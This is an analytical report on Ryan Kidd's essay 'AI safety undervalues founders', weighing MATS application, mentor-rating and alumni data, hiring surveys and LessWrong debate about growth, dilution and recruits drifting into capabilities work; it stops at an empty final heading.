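# Ryan Kidd's "AI safety undervalues founders" and the field's talent pipeline

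## What does Kidd argue, and about which field?

*AI safety undervalues founders* is an essay by Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers. Kidd published it in November 2025 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites that host much of the field's internal debate. It was online by 16 November, the date of the earliest saved copy.

Kidd argues that people in AI safety give too little status and support to founders, meaning people who start new non-profit or for-profit organisations to reduce risks from AI. He says the same about field-building, which covers training, recruiting, events, shared offices and other work that enlarges or strengthens the field. He also wants many more researchers, and he believes that a lack of founders and training programmes is the main limit on their number.

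### The field and its talent pipeline

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people do this work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent organisations. Redwood Research studies how developers could keep control of models that might act against them, METR tests what models can do, and GovAI works on policy. Goodfire, a for-profit company, studies what happens inside neural networks. Other organisations focus on field-building. For example, BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London bring together researchers, visitors and funders.

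Most of the non-profits rely on grants, and the largest source is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. On the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026, Kidd said that smaller funders such as Longview Philanthropy try to fill gaps left by Coefficient Giving but struggle to find any. Individuals also donate. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that he personally donates to MATS.

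The talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and jobs through which newcomers reach this work. A typical route might start with an online BlueDot course, continue with a part-time remote project through the SPAR programme, and lead to a full-time fellowship of about three months at MATS, Astra, Pivotal or LASR Labs. The next step is a job or a grant for independent work. The route used to be less formal. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives results from a 2023 survey that asked 329 people what had drawn them in. 25% put a university group among their top four influences, and 20% put 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Those answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, before most of the fellowships reached their present size.

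MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs new researchers (called fellows, or scholars in older texts) with experienced mentors. The organisers picked the pilot's five participants from an early version of the BlueDot course. These participants spent six weeks in a reading group and then two months on a research project. BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, describes growth from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and a plan to grow tenfold again. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that the admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

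Kidd was one of the five. He had done a doctorate in physics in Australia while running a university group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. During the pilot he travelled to Berkeley and gave the organisers a list of recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Oliver Zhang, one of the original founders, left to start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Christian Smith joined, and he and Kidd have led MATS since. Kidd did not start MATS in the strict sense, but he turned a small pilot into a large institution and also helped to found LISA. He calls himself a founder, and the loose meaning of that word matters later in this report.

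### The argument, step by step

Kidd calls the essay "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like" and says it was "coauthored with ChatGPT", without saying which parts the chatbot supplied. He also declares an "obvious" conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder. If readers came to admire training programmes more, MATS would probably find it easier to hire and raise money. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the several steps where Kidd offers his impression and no data.

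Kidd begins with multiplier effects, the impact of making many other people's work possible or better. A researcher who joins an existing team adds one person's output, whereas someone who sets up a new research group or training programme may open up dozens of careers. One commenter argued that a new hire should be compared with the next-best candidate, but that without a founder, the organisation and every job in it might not exist.

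Kidd's target is a field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of roughly 33% to 78% every year. The target is his judgement about what the world needs, and he does not derive it from anything. At this step he also gives his only figures from inside the field, reporting that applications to MATS are growing much faster than the supply of "deployed research talent". He concludes that training programmes and founders are "the primary constraints" on growth. The growth rates are not enough to support this causal claim, because a shortage of jobs, money or experienced supervisors could produce the same gap.

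Kidd also thinks that the people most alert to AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, and that such people rarely win over venture capitalists or release a first product quickly. If that is right, arguments about AI risk will attract few natural founders, and the field has to seek out people with more appetite for risk. This generalisation about personality sounds plausible, but he cites no survey or study to support it.

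Kidd argues that the founders who do appear face the wrong incentives. Research roles often bring higher status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, so a talented person does better by becoming a researcher. These claims could be checked, but the essay gives no salary figures and no count of would-be founders who gave up. Kidd gave the best support for the claim about access later, on Into AI Safety, where he explained that researchers can follow a path already laid out by academia: publish a strong paper and get a reference from a leading name. Founders have no such path, yet funders still want references. He said that many good projects therefore go unfunded, and not necessarily because money is short. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that other funders can barely find anything worthwhile that Coefficient Giving has missed, unless no funder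 ever hears about the missing projects. Kidd himself credits a workshop held in the winter of 2021–22 by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, with giving him the connections he needed to expand MATS.

Finally, Kidd argues that the timing is right because AI safety, "or at least security", is on the verge of becoming mainstream. He cites recent polls showing growing public concern and venture capital investment in AI security start-ups, including AISLE, Theorem and Lucid Computing. He also notes that an unlikely coalition, including Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and child-safety campaigners, helped defeat Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that public interest and capital are arriving, and that if safety-minded founders don't use them, "worse alternatives" will. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, also from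 November 2025, makes a similar case by analogy with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, and presents the dangers of AI as an opportunity for the right founders.

The events are on record, but the prediction about where the money would otherwise go is a guess. The qualifier "or at least security" is important because a company that protects AI systems from hackers may do nothing about a model that pursues goals its makers never intended. A boom in security companies therefore need not mean much for companies working on that second problem.

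Kidd concludes that the field should deliberately raise the status of founders and field-builders and make it easier to start organisations. This is a value judgement, and the word "undervalues" in the title is partly one too. Showing that a group has too little status requires an estimate of how much its work is worth and evidence of how people treat it. Kidd relies mostly on the argument about multipliers for the first and on impressions for the second.

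### Three explanations

Kidd traces the problem to three causes, the first of which is the field's academic roots. AI safety became popular through effective altruism and rationalism, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. He says the founders of these movements were mostly academics and technology workers who did their own work rather than managing others. The culture they left behind values rigour, moral scruple and the lone genius. Borrowing terms from rationalists, he says it admires "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than "king power", such as raising and directing an army of researchers. Kidd himself supports effective altruism, as he states in the Foresight Institute's profile *Ryan Kidd*.

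He also blames a lack of publicity. When 80,000 Hours interviews founders on its podcast, Kidd writes, it almost always picks ones with research-heavy roles, and organisations such as BlueDot, MATS and Constellation get little attention. He adds that 80,000 Hours' career guide to founding new projects "feels like a stub". Kidd gives no count of guests to support his claim about the podcast, though anyone could make one.

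His third cause is funders' aversion to growth. He writes that grantmakers have throttled young organisations, sometimes on purpose, and that founders have learned not to count on support for ambitious plans, though he allows that throttling is right in some cases. He cites an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would cause dilution, a fall in the field's average quality or shared understanding. He notes that the leading AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, "apparently unconcerned by dilution". An earlier post of his discusses how MATS addresses the memo's worry. But he does not show that the memo changed any funder's decisions, and the contrast with the AI companies proves little, since they can pay for growth out of investment and sales.

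The record on funders is more mixed than he suggests. In March 2022 Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that her team hoped to fund projects that would let it "sharply scale up" its grantmaking. She considered it a mistake not to have hired faster or pushed harder for promising opportunities that were difficult to evaluate. Kidd remembers everyone getting their projects funded in the summer of 2022, with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX "floating around". MATS took none of it, and he considers MATS one of the few projects from that period to have survived. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the sudden loss of a major funder is at least as plausible an explanation for later caution as a memo about dilution.

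MATS's own history also weakens Kidd's claim about growth. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he studied how Open Philanthropy made its decisions and had MATS's mentors chosen by a committee of the same experts it consulted, and that the funder responded with more and more money. So at least one field-building organisation got the funder's backing to grow quickly. It did so by winning the confidence of the funder's own advisers, which gives some support to Kidd's point about access.

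### Who counts as a founder?

Throughout the essay, Kidd contrasts "founders and field-builders" with "researchers and prolific writers", but many people belong to both groups. He names eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and takes them as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building. The same examples could equally be a sign that founders do well in the field.

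In the first long reply under the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, asked whether the central example of a founder in AI safety wasn't someone who had founded Anthropic or OpenAI. Kidd answered with a list of sixteen other organisations, including Redwood and METR. Around twelve of them mainly do research or testing, and only four (BlueDot, Constellation, MATS and Horizon) mainly train people, house them or place them in jobs.

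Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and one of the eight founders on Kidd's list, said he did not quite understand the distinction. He argued that a chief executive has to know the area the company works in and form very good views about where it is heading. In AI safety the product is often research, and hiring talented people is a key input, so he thinks it makes sense to spend much of his time thinking about Redwood's research. He added that nobody finds it odd that Elon Musk knows a lot about rockets and talks to engineers about them. Shlegeris's Redwood staff page, *Buck Shlegeris*, describes his work as "research and writing".

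Still, Shlegeris thought he was more drawn to novel intellectual work than was best for Redwood, and that status and social pressure in the AI safety community probably led him to take worse actions. He also suggested that Kidd feels the problem more keenly than other executives do. He thought many people in the field undervalue multiplier work, which makes MATS a less prestigious employer and makes it harder for MATS to hire.

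In reply, Kidd agreed that researchers should generally lead research start-ups, and said he had been trying to make two related points. The first is that status pulls people towards research, so the field has fewer founders than it should, and that successful founders tend to resemble professors who head university laboratories. The second, which he called implied, is that founders can do a great deal of good outside research, in field-building, advocacy or product development, and that people systematically undervalue this work relative to its impact. When asked whether the second point also covered non-researchers leading research organisations, Kidd said it did not, and observed that even large research non-profits such as RAND tend to have leaders with research experience.

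The clarified version is narrower than the title and easier to defend. Its complaint about undervalued work is mainly about people who build courses, campaigns and products, and largely leaves out Shlegeris's kind of founder. A shortage of people able to lead research groups would therefore be relevant to Kidd's claim about numbers, but it would not show that anyone undervalues the founder of a training programme.

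## Does the evidence show a shortage of founders?

The only numbers Kidd gives for his argument are three growth rates, and he later changed two of them. In the copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* saved on 16 November 2025, applications to mentor at MATS were growing 1.5x a year and applications from would-be fellows "even faster", while "deployed research talent" grew only 1.25x. In the copy saved on 6 May 2026, the rates are 2.2x for mentors, 1.8x for fellows and still 1.25x for deployed research talent.

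Kidd gives no source for any of these rates, and neither the post nor the comments under it explain the change. He may have added a newer round of applications or measured from a different year. The new figure for fellows, 1.8x a year, also fits badly with Transformer's report that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, which is about 2.7x a year. Three years of growth at 1.8x would give less than a sixfold rise.

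In the first version, the number of would-be fellows was growing faster than the number of would-be mentors, as one would expect in a field short of supervisors. Would-be mentors are growing faster in the later version, so the comparison no longer suggests a lack of people willing to supervise.

### Where the 1.25x probably comes from

Kidd does not define "deployed research talent" either. His most likely source is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), to which Kidd contributed data. McAleese listed 70 technical AI safety organisations, estimated how many full-time staff each had, and fitted an exponential curve to the data for 2010 to 2025. He estimated that the number of organisations grew 24% a year and the number of staff 21%.

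These numbers are rough. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, objected that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics and several Chinese groups. McAleese had also listed the commenter's own centre with 10 staff, when the true figure was nearer 18. He agreed that he was using staff at self-described AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

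If this is where the 1.25x comes from, Kidd is comparing applications to one programme with employment across a whole field. Applications to a programme can grow much faster than its field, especially if it advertises, as MATS has done on The Cognitive Revolution. McAleese's figures also don't suggest that founders are scarcer than staff, since the number of organisations grew slightly faster than the number of people working in them. The difference is too small to prove anything, but a severe shortage of founders would tend to make the number of organisations grow more slowly than the number of staff.

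### The arithmetic

Taking Kidd's rates at face value, compounding them over his eight-year horizon gives the following.

| Growth per year | Size after eight years | What the rate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 6x | Deployed research talent |
| 1.33x | 10x | Low end of Kidd's goal |
| 1.5x | 26x | Mentor applications, November 2025 version |
| 1.78x | 100x | High end of Kidd's goal |
| 1.8x | 110x | Fellow applications, May 2026 version |
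| 2.2x | about 550x | Mentor applications, May 2026 version |

Kidd is right that growth of 1.25x a year is too slow for his goal, but the size of the shortfall depends on which end of the goal he means. At the current rate, the field would reach the low end, tenfold growth, in a little over ten years, which is about two years late. A hundredfold increase would take more than twenty years.

Kidd wants to enlarge the AI safety field, but the 1.25x growth rate covers only researchers. McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of 40% a year and already above the low end of Kidd's range. Some of that rise probably comes from more thorough counting, and some comes from government bodies such as the European AI Office, where McAleese counts 50 people. The technical side alone grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year. So whether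 the field is growing too slowly for a tenfold increase depends partly on whether policy and advocacy staff are included.

### Other explanations for the gap

If applications to MATS grow 1.8x a year and placements grow 1.25x, the number of applicants per newly placed researcher rises by 44% a year. A shortage of founders could cause this, because people can't take jobs at organisations that nobody has started, but so could several other things.

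Applying takes little effort. One person can apply to several programmes and try again the following year, so applications can soar without a matching rise in the number of people ready to do the work. MATS is also not the only highly selective programme. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Where places go unfilled, admission standards are limiting growth, and another programme with the same standards would not help much. Zurek adds that selection is error-prone because staff facing thousands of applications have little time for each. Some rejected applicants may be as good as those who get in.

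A lack of money does not seem to be holding back MATS itself. Kidd called it "well-funded" even while seeking donations to add an autumn fellowship and expand the summer and winter ones. Smaller programmes may be more constrained by funding.

A lack of jobs looks like a more serious rival explanation. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Neav Topaz, Alexandra Bates and a co-author who writes as agucova estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is around twice the workforce McAleese counted a few months earlier. If that workforce grows by 25% to 40% a year, it will add only a few hundred jobs annually. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because McAleese undercounts the field, some fellowships are part-time, and some people do more than one. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with Kidd's claim that training programmes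 are a primary constraint. It fits better with a lack of organisations for trainees to join, and so with the other half of his claim, about founders.

But existing organisations could also create those jobs, and MATS has looked into why they don't create more. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. His main finding was that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little guidance. Some larger organisations clearly had room to grow but couldn't hire because of headcount rules.

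This complicates the case for founders, because a new research group needs senior people too. If its founder recruits them from existing groups, those groups are left short instead. A founder eases the shortage only by bringing in experienced people from outside the field or by developing supervisors faster than existing organisations do. Some of the best evidence for this rival explanation comes from Kidd's own organisation, and Kidd gave Teichman guidance and helped edit the report.

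The finding is also compatible with the rapid growth in mentor applications, because MATS turns down most applicants, and someone willing to guide a fellow for three months may not be available for a permanent job supervising staff.

### Fellows who became founders

In a comment under his post, Kidd wrote that about 10% of MATS alumni had "founded something". He said he had done little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested fellows to chat. He did not claim credit for all of these founders, since he expects most were already interested in founding things.

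MATS and Kidd have described the 10% in different ways. When MATS invited applications for its ninth programme, it said that 10% of those who graduated before 2025 had co-founded *active* AI safety or security start-ups. Elsewhere Kidd said the same group had founded "orgs or teams", which could include a new team inside an existing company. MATS's later call for summer 2026 applicants gave a total of 446 fellows and said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem. If the share holds for all 446, roughly 45 people have co-founded start-ups. The number of start-ups would be smaller, because some of these people co-founded the same one.

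After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the fellows they assessed could start a new AI safety organisation within a year. They thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. These were opinions about the fellows' ability, and the report does not show how many of the 16% went on to try to start an organisation.

Both sides can use the 10% figure. A sceptic can argue that one in ten people chosen for their research ability became founders with hardly any encouragement, so low status can't be deterring them much. Kidd infers that founders come forward once someone makes the option clear, which would mean that a proper effort would produce more. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says his organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". That supports the view that programmes help to create founders, though it is one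 testimonial, which MATS chose for an advertisement.

Deciding between these readings would require knowing how many similar people start organisations without going through MATS. It would also require knowing how many founders the field could use, which the percentage does not measure.

### Whom do organisations struggle to hire?

Most other evidence comes from asking organisations whom they want to employ. The best-known example is now history. In early 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues, a MATS team that included Kidd, interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. From them the team drew three types of researcher:

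- **Connectors** develop original ideas that link theory to experiments, and sometimes open up new lines of research.
- **Iterators** design and run experiments quickly, usually within a line of research that already exists.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research themselves but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Organisations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, because they needed managers by the time they reached about 20 people. Hardly anyone wanted to hire a Connector, unless it was an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

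Yet most small research organisations had grown up around one Connector who founded them to pursue a particular idea, so they did not need a second. Low demand for Connectors as employees is therefore weak evidence of whether the field needs more founders. Organisations do not normally advertise for someone to start a rival organisation, so a survey of hiring needs will nearly always miss even a severe shortage of founders. Funders' views are better evidence. Those who supported independent researchers told the team they had plenty of talented applicants and would rather see proposals in a few established directions than many speculative new ones. At least in 2024, they did not feel short of people with new agendas.

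By late 2025 expectations had shifted, and most of the technical organisations in Teichman's study thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing. When the host of Into AI Safety asked Kidd for the easiest opportunities in field-building, he named Amplifiers, comparing them to technical programme managers. A good Amplifier might found a training programme, as Kidd more or less did, but most of the vacancies he had in mind are for people who help run something that already exists.

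Topaz and colleagues make the strongest recent case for a shortage outside research. They count seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in total, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026. They also say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies frequently attract between zero and five, despite hundreds of applications. They base this on two years of running programmes, conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and anecdotes from unnamed organisations.

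The count of places is weaker evidence than it looks. The same authors estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so the ratio of non-research to research fellows is not far from the ratio among existing jobs. The figures for qualified applicants are much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check them. The authors also had a stake in the conclusion, because the post announced a new residency for generalists run by their organisations, Kairos and Constellation.

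The larger problem for Kidd's argument is that the authors' "generalist" category combines founders with programme managers, chiefs of staff and other operational staff, and they give no separate figure for founders. Only two of the seven programmes, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, are for people starting organisations. The others train journalists, policy staff, communicators and organisers of university groups. A field could be very short of programme managers and still have all the founders it needs. A shortage of managers might even make founding less useful, since every new organisation needs someone to run its hiring and finances.

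People who study the problem also disagree about what these managers lack. Topaz and colleagues think most generalist roles need someone who already knows the field well. Several participants in another interview study, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, said that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. If they are right, part of the shortage comes from looking for candidates in too small a circle. Low hiring rates do not settle the question. Kidd has said that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles, but he attributes this to the large number of applicants.

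### Looking for founders directly

Zurek directly examined whether AI safety has too few founders and reported finding no "solid evidence" that it does. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a handful turn out to matter. No incubator appears to have published anything saying that promising founders are scarce. The review is limited because Zurek had worked around AI safety for only four months when it came out, and because most of it, Zurek says, leans heavily on material from Kidd and MATS. That reliance makes the negative result more striking, since one would expect Kidd's own writing to contain the evidence.

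Zurek does think the field probably needs more leaders, having heard of several organisations that searched a long time for one. Such a shortage can be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a director leaves and nobody suitable applies. But these organisations already exist, so their searches show a need for executives, and only indirectly a need for founders.

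There are hints in Kidd's favour too. Under the post, a field-builder wrote that they knew "quite a few" competent builders who had come into contact with AI safety and then left, partly because researchers get so much more respect. Kidd said that many funders and founders have a long list of projects they want someone to start, and that he has one himself. If funders would pay for those projects today and nobody will lead them, there is a shortage of founders. Nobody in the discussion, including Kidd, said how many of the projects had money waiting. Kidd also mentioned that Catalyze Impact had received "tons of applications" from researchers, so there is no lack of people willing to try.

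Zurek suggests that the field may already have enough potential founders but too little infrastructure to support them, which would reconcile these observations. This fits Kidd's complaint about references, since people usually win over incubators and funders through a research career, which screens out those whose main talent is building organisations. Some hiring managers defend that filter because, they say, they can teach a researcher to manage but can't easily give a manager the technical understanding to decide which research matters. If Zurek is right, however, the people Kidd wants are already applying, and money, references and experienced colleagues would help them more than raising the status of founders.

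## Would more founders and faster growth help?

Most critics of *AI safety undervalues founders* also want more founders. Oliver Habryka wrote that many more people should start organisations. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the inner workings of neural networks, said he would be very excited to see more good founders. The critics objected to Kidd's reasons and to the kind of founder they expected his advice to produce. The debate took place on LessWrong, and the EA Forum copy drew no substantive discussion.

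Habryka also thought growth was a poor reason to found anything. He wrote that someone who just wants a bigger field can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research organisation FAR.AI, which can take on a great many people, though he thinks the consequences would often be bad. Kidd replied that a great founder would grow the field more by starting a research group or training programme.

### Can selection keep standards up?

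Kidd says he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach brings in many weak candidates, funders and advanced programmes such as MATS can turn them down, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow growth as a last resort. He adds that growth need not lower the field's average quality, because most smart people work on something else. Even if it did, he expects a larger field to do more good overall.

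Habryka answered that many of the people a field turns down will feel that it owes them something, and that their continued efforts to get in will make applications and other signs of talent less informative. In the worst case, he thinks, groups of them will try to weaken the field's judgement. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure while selecting people for MATS, LISA and the funding platform Manifund, but that it might come with time. Another commenter pointed out that investment banks and consulting firms do fine even though applicants game their criteria, but conceded that AI safety often gets poor feedback, which makes it harder to notice when someone is only trying to look good.

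The argument turned to MATS when Kidd said that its bar had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished. He thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse, and claimed that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called that claim incorrect. He supported his own view by citing MATS's acceptance rate, its mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and scores on a coding test called CodeSignal.

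MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). This drop can't settle the dispute, because an acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as who gets in. If 100 people apply and a programme takes the best 33, another 1,000 weaker applicants would lower the rate to 3% without changing who the fellows are. Habryka's theory also predicts a falling rate, because he worries about a growing crowd of people trying to get in. Kidd agreed that the figure was not counter-evidence on its own.

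The mentor ratings are better evidence, and an unsigned analysis of MATS's records from May 2026 makes it possible to check them. The averages and high scores below come from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, and the correlations from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Average mentor rating out of 10 | Fellows with 8 or more | Correlation between coding score and rating |
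|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 7.20 | 22% | no figure |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 7.52 | 40% | +0.02 |

The first three cohorts in the analysis had finished when Kidd wrote, and their ratings are flat. The fourth was rated higher, but MATS measured quality somewhat differently from cohort to cohort. Kidd may have had a longer period in mind, since the analysis leaves out the earliest programmes. The ratings don't show the continuous decline that Habryka saw either, although mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect.

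Rising coding scores are even weaker evidence. The scores predicted admission to MATS fairly well, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. This may be partly because MATS used the test to choose fellows, so most of those admitted had good scores, and a narrow range of scores can hide a real relationship.

One detail that favours Habryka is that in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission (correlations between −0.18 and −0.33). The pattern had mostly disappeared by 9.0. It could also be a side effect of selection. If a programme admits some people for their coding and others for commitment, the two will be negatively correlated among its fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants.

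Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd basically agreed about what mentors wanted, and called it "a feature, not a bug". MATS's form does ask mentors about safety knowledge and commitment, as well as research execution and skill in the subject. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. Mentors who like a fellow's work seem to score that fellow higher on everything, so the overall rating can't show whether fellows understand AI risk less well than they used to.

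A participant in both MATS 4.0 and MATS 8.0, two years apart, guessed that quality had declined slightly. They remembered more impressive people in 4.0, but also more "very incompetent" ones. A few fellows in 8.0 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's memory, but it suggests how Kidd and Habryka could both be partly right. Stricter selection may have removed the weakest fellows and some of the most unusual ones, including some who would have been among the best. Another commenter's simpler explanation was that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom had now been through the programme.

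Kidd's general claim depends on how well programmes can tell good applicants from bad ones, and MATS's data are not very encouraging. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentor ratings, depending on the cohort. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and a language model did the first screening. Returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly by getting through the early stages. They may have become better researchers, or they may have learned how the process works, as Habryka would expect. A member of the MATS team had earlier commented on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* that fellows' work repeatedly surprised the team by being better or worse than expected.

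If selection is this noisy, the quality of the people selected depends heavily on who applies. Kidd's case is stronger if outreach attracts better applicants, but weaker if a prestigious fellowship attracts people who mainly want the credential.

Fast growth can also dilute a field in a way that selection doesn't prevent. One commenter compared the problem to "Eternal September", a name for the time when newcomers to the early internet began arriving too fast for regular users to teach them its customs. Above a certain rate of growth, new people learn mostly from one another because they don't have time to absorb what the field knows and pass it on. The commenter added that filtering takes up skilled people's time, and that weak newcomers in local groups hold others back before they reach a selective programme.

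This objection has little force against the low end of Kidd's growth target, but a good deal against the high end. Kidd reports that the number of researchers is growing 25% a year. By a rough calculation that ignores departures, about a fifth of them therefore joined in the past year. Growth of 33%, the low end, would raise that share to a quarter. At 78%, the high end, 44% would be in their first year and two-thirds would have joined within the past two years.

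The dispute over MATS is partly about what would make advanced AI safe. Habryka believes Kimi K2, a Chinese model, would be about as safe as Anthropic's models if someone scaled it to superintelligence. He thinks applied safety work has mostly produced evidence of how hard the problem is, so the field needs people with good strategic judgement far more than skilled experimenters. Kidd thinks applied work helps lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, and that the field has to keep up as AI companies grow. Someone who believes that can be happy with fellows who run excellent experiments but seldom discuss strategy.

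### When a multiplier points the wrong way

Kidd's case for founders starts from their multiplier effects, which also amplify mistakes. Jeremy Gillen argued in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* that these effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because recruits drift from the real problem towards an easier and ultimately useless one. He cited MATS as an example, accusing it of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment.

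Kidd replied that the accusation concerned two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He called it a tough decision, which MATS had made with advice from its expert committee and feedback from past fellows. Gillen confirmed that he meant those two mentors and said he knew no details. He described his own comment as a low-effort criticism and said MATS was the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he stood by his main point and added that deferring to a committee doesn't relieve Kidd of responsibility for which research MATS supports. He said most of his disagreement is with the majority of the field. If the majority has chosen the wrong problems, even a well-run programme that expands its work will mostly produce more research on those problems.

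Another commenter helped with recruiting between 2018 and 2020 at the AIRCS workshops, which introduced programmers to AI risk on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later that participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it in 2025.

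The commenter called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that produce the opposite of their intended effect. They guessed that the workshops had still done more good than harm. The general lesson was that a short conversation can redirect someone's career, while the person who started it learns little about the recruit and has almost no control over what they do next. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about strategy.

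Kidd shared the fear but thought MATS had a better record. He estimated that about 2% of its alumni do capabilities work at the leading AI companies and 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. He had first written that 27% were at the leading companies, which alarmed the commenter. He then clarified that the 27% covered all for-profit companies and was a share of the 80% of alumni who work on AI safety, or 22% of all alumni. Among MATS's 446 fellows, that would be roughly nine people in capabilities work and nearly 100 in for-profit safety work. The second group includes people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind as well as at safety start-ups, and Kidd did not give separate figures.

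The low figure for capabilities work also needs some caution. It leaves out such work at smaller companies, and the line between safety and capabilities work can be unclear. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, from 2024, put one of 72 respondents (1.4%) in capabilities work, but its text listed three people because two had answered too late for the statistics. One of the three was on a team that trains new models at Anthropic, and another described working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. MATS's 2026 analysis warns that its later alumni survey was voluntary and skews towards engaged and successful alumni. People who had moved into capabilities work might well be less keen to reply.

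The 22% matters more, because it is much larger and because people disagree about whether it counts as a success. Kidd said he could understand the view that those alumni were mainly making their employers look responsible, though on balance he disagreed. Habryka thinks companies have pressured huge numbers of safety researchers to understate the risks. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts affected which projects researchers were willing to start. One account doesn't show how common this is, but it shows how a recruit could hold the intended job without doing the intended work.

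There is decent evidence that field-building changes careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their path. But a survey of people who work in AI safety leaves out those who left for capabilities work, such as the recruit from the AIRCS workshops.

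Kidd accepted that some of the companies his alumni join today may later look as bad to the field as OpenAI does now. He saw no remedy beyond encouraging people to be deliberate about their careers. He also thinks AI safety must grow to have a chance of solving the problem in time, and that some people will inevitably do harm as a result. Growing anyway is a reasonable bet if time is short and the field is far too small. It looks much worse if, as the commenter suggested might be true, there are currently more easy ways to increase AI risk than to reduce it.

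### How much experience does a founder need?

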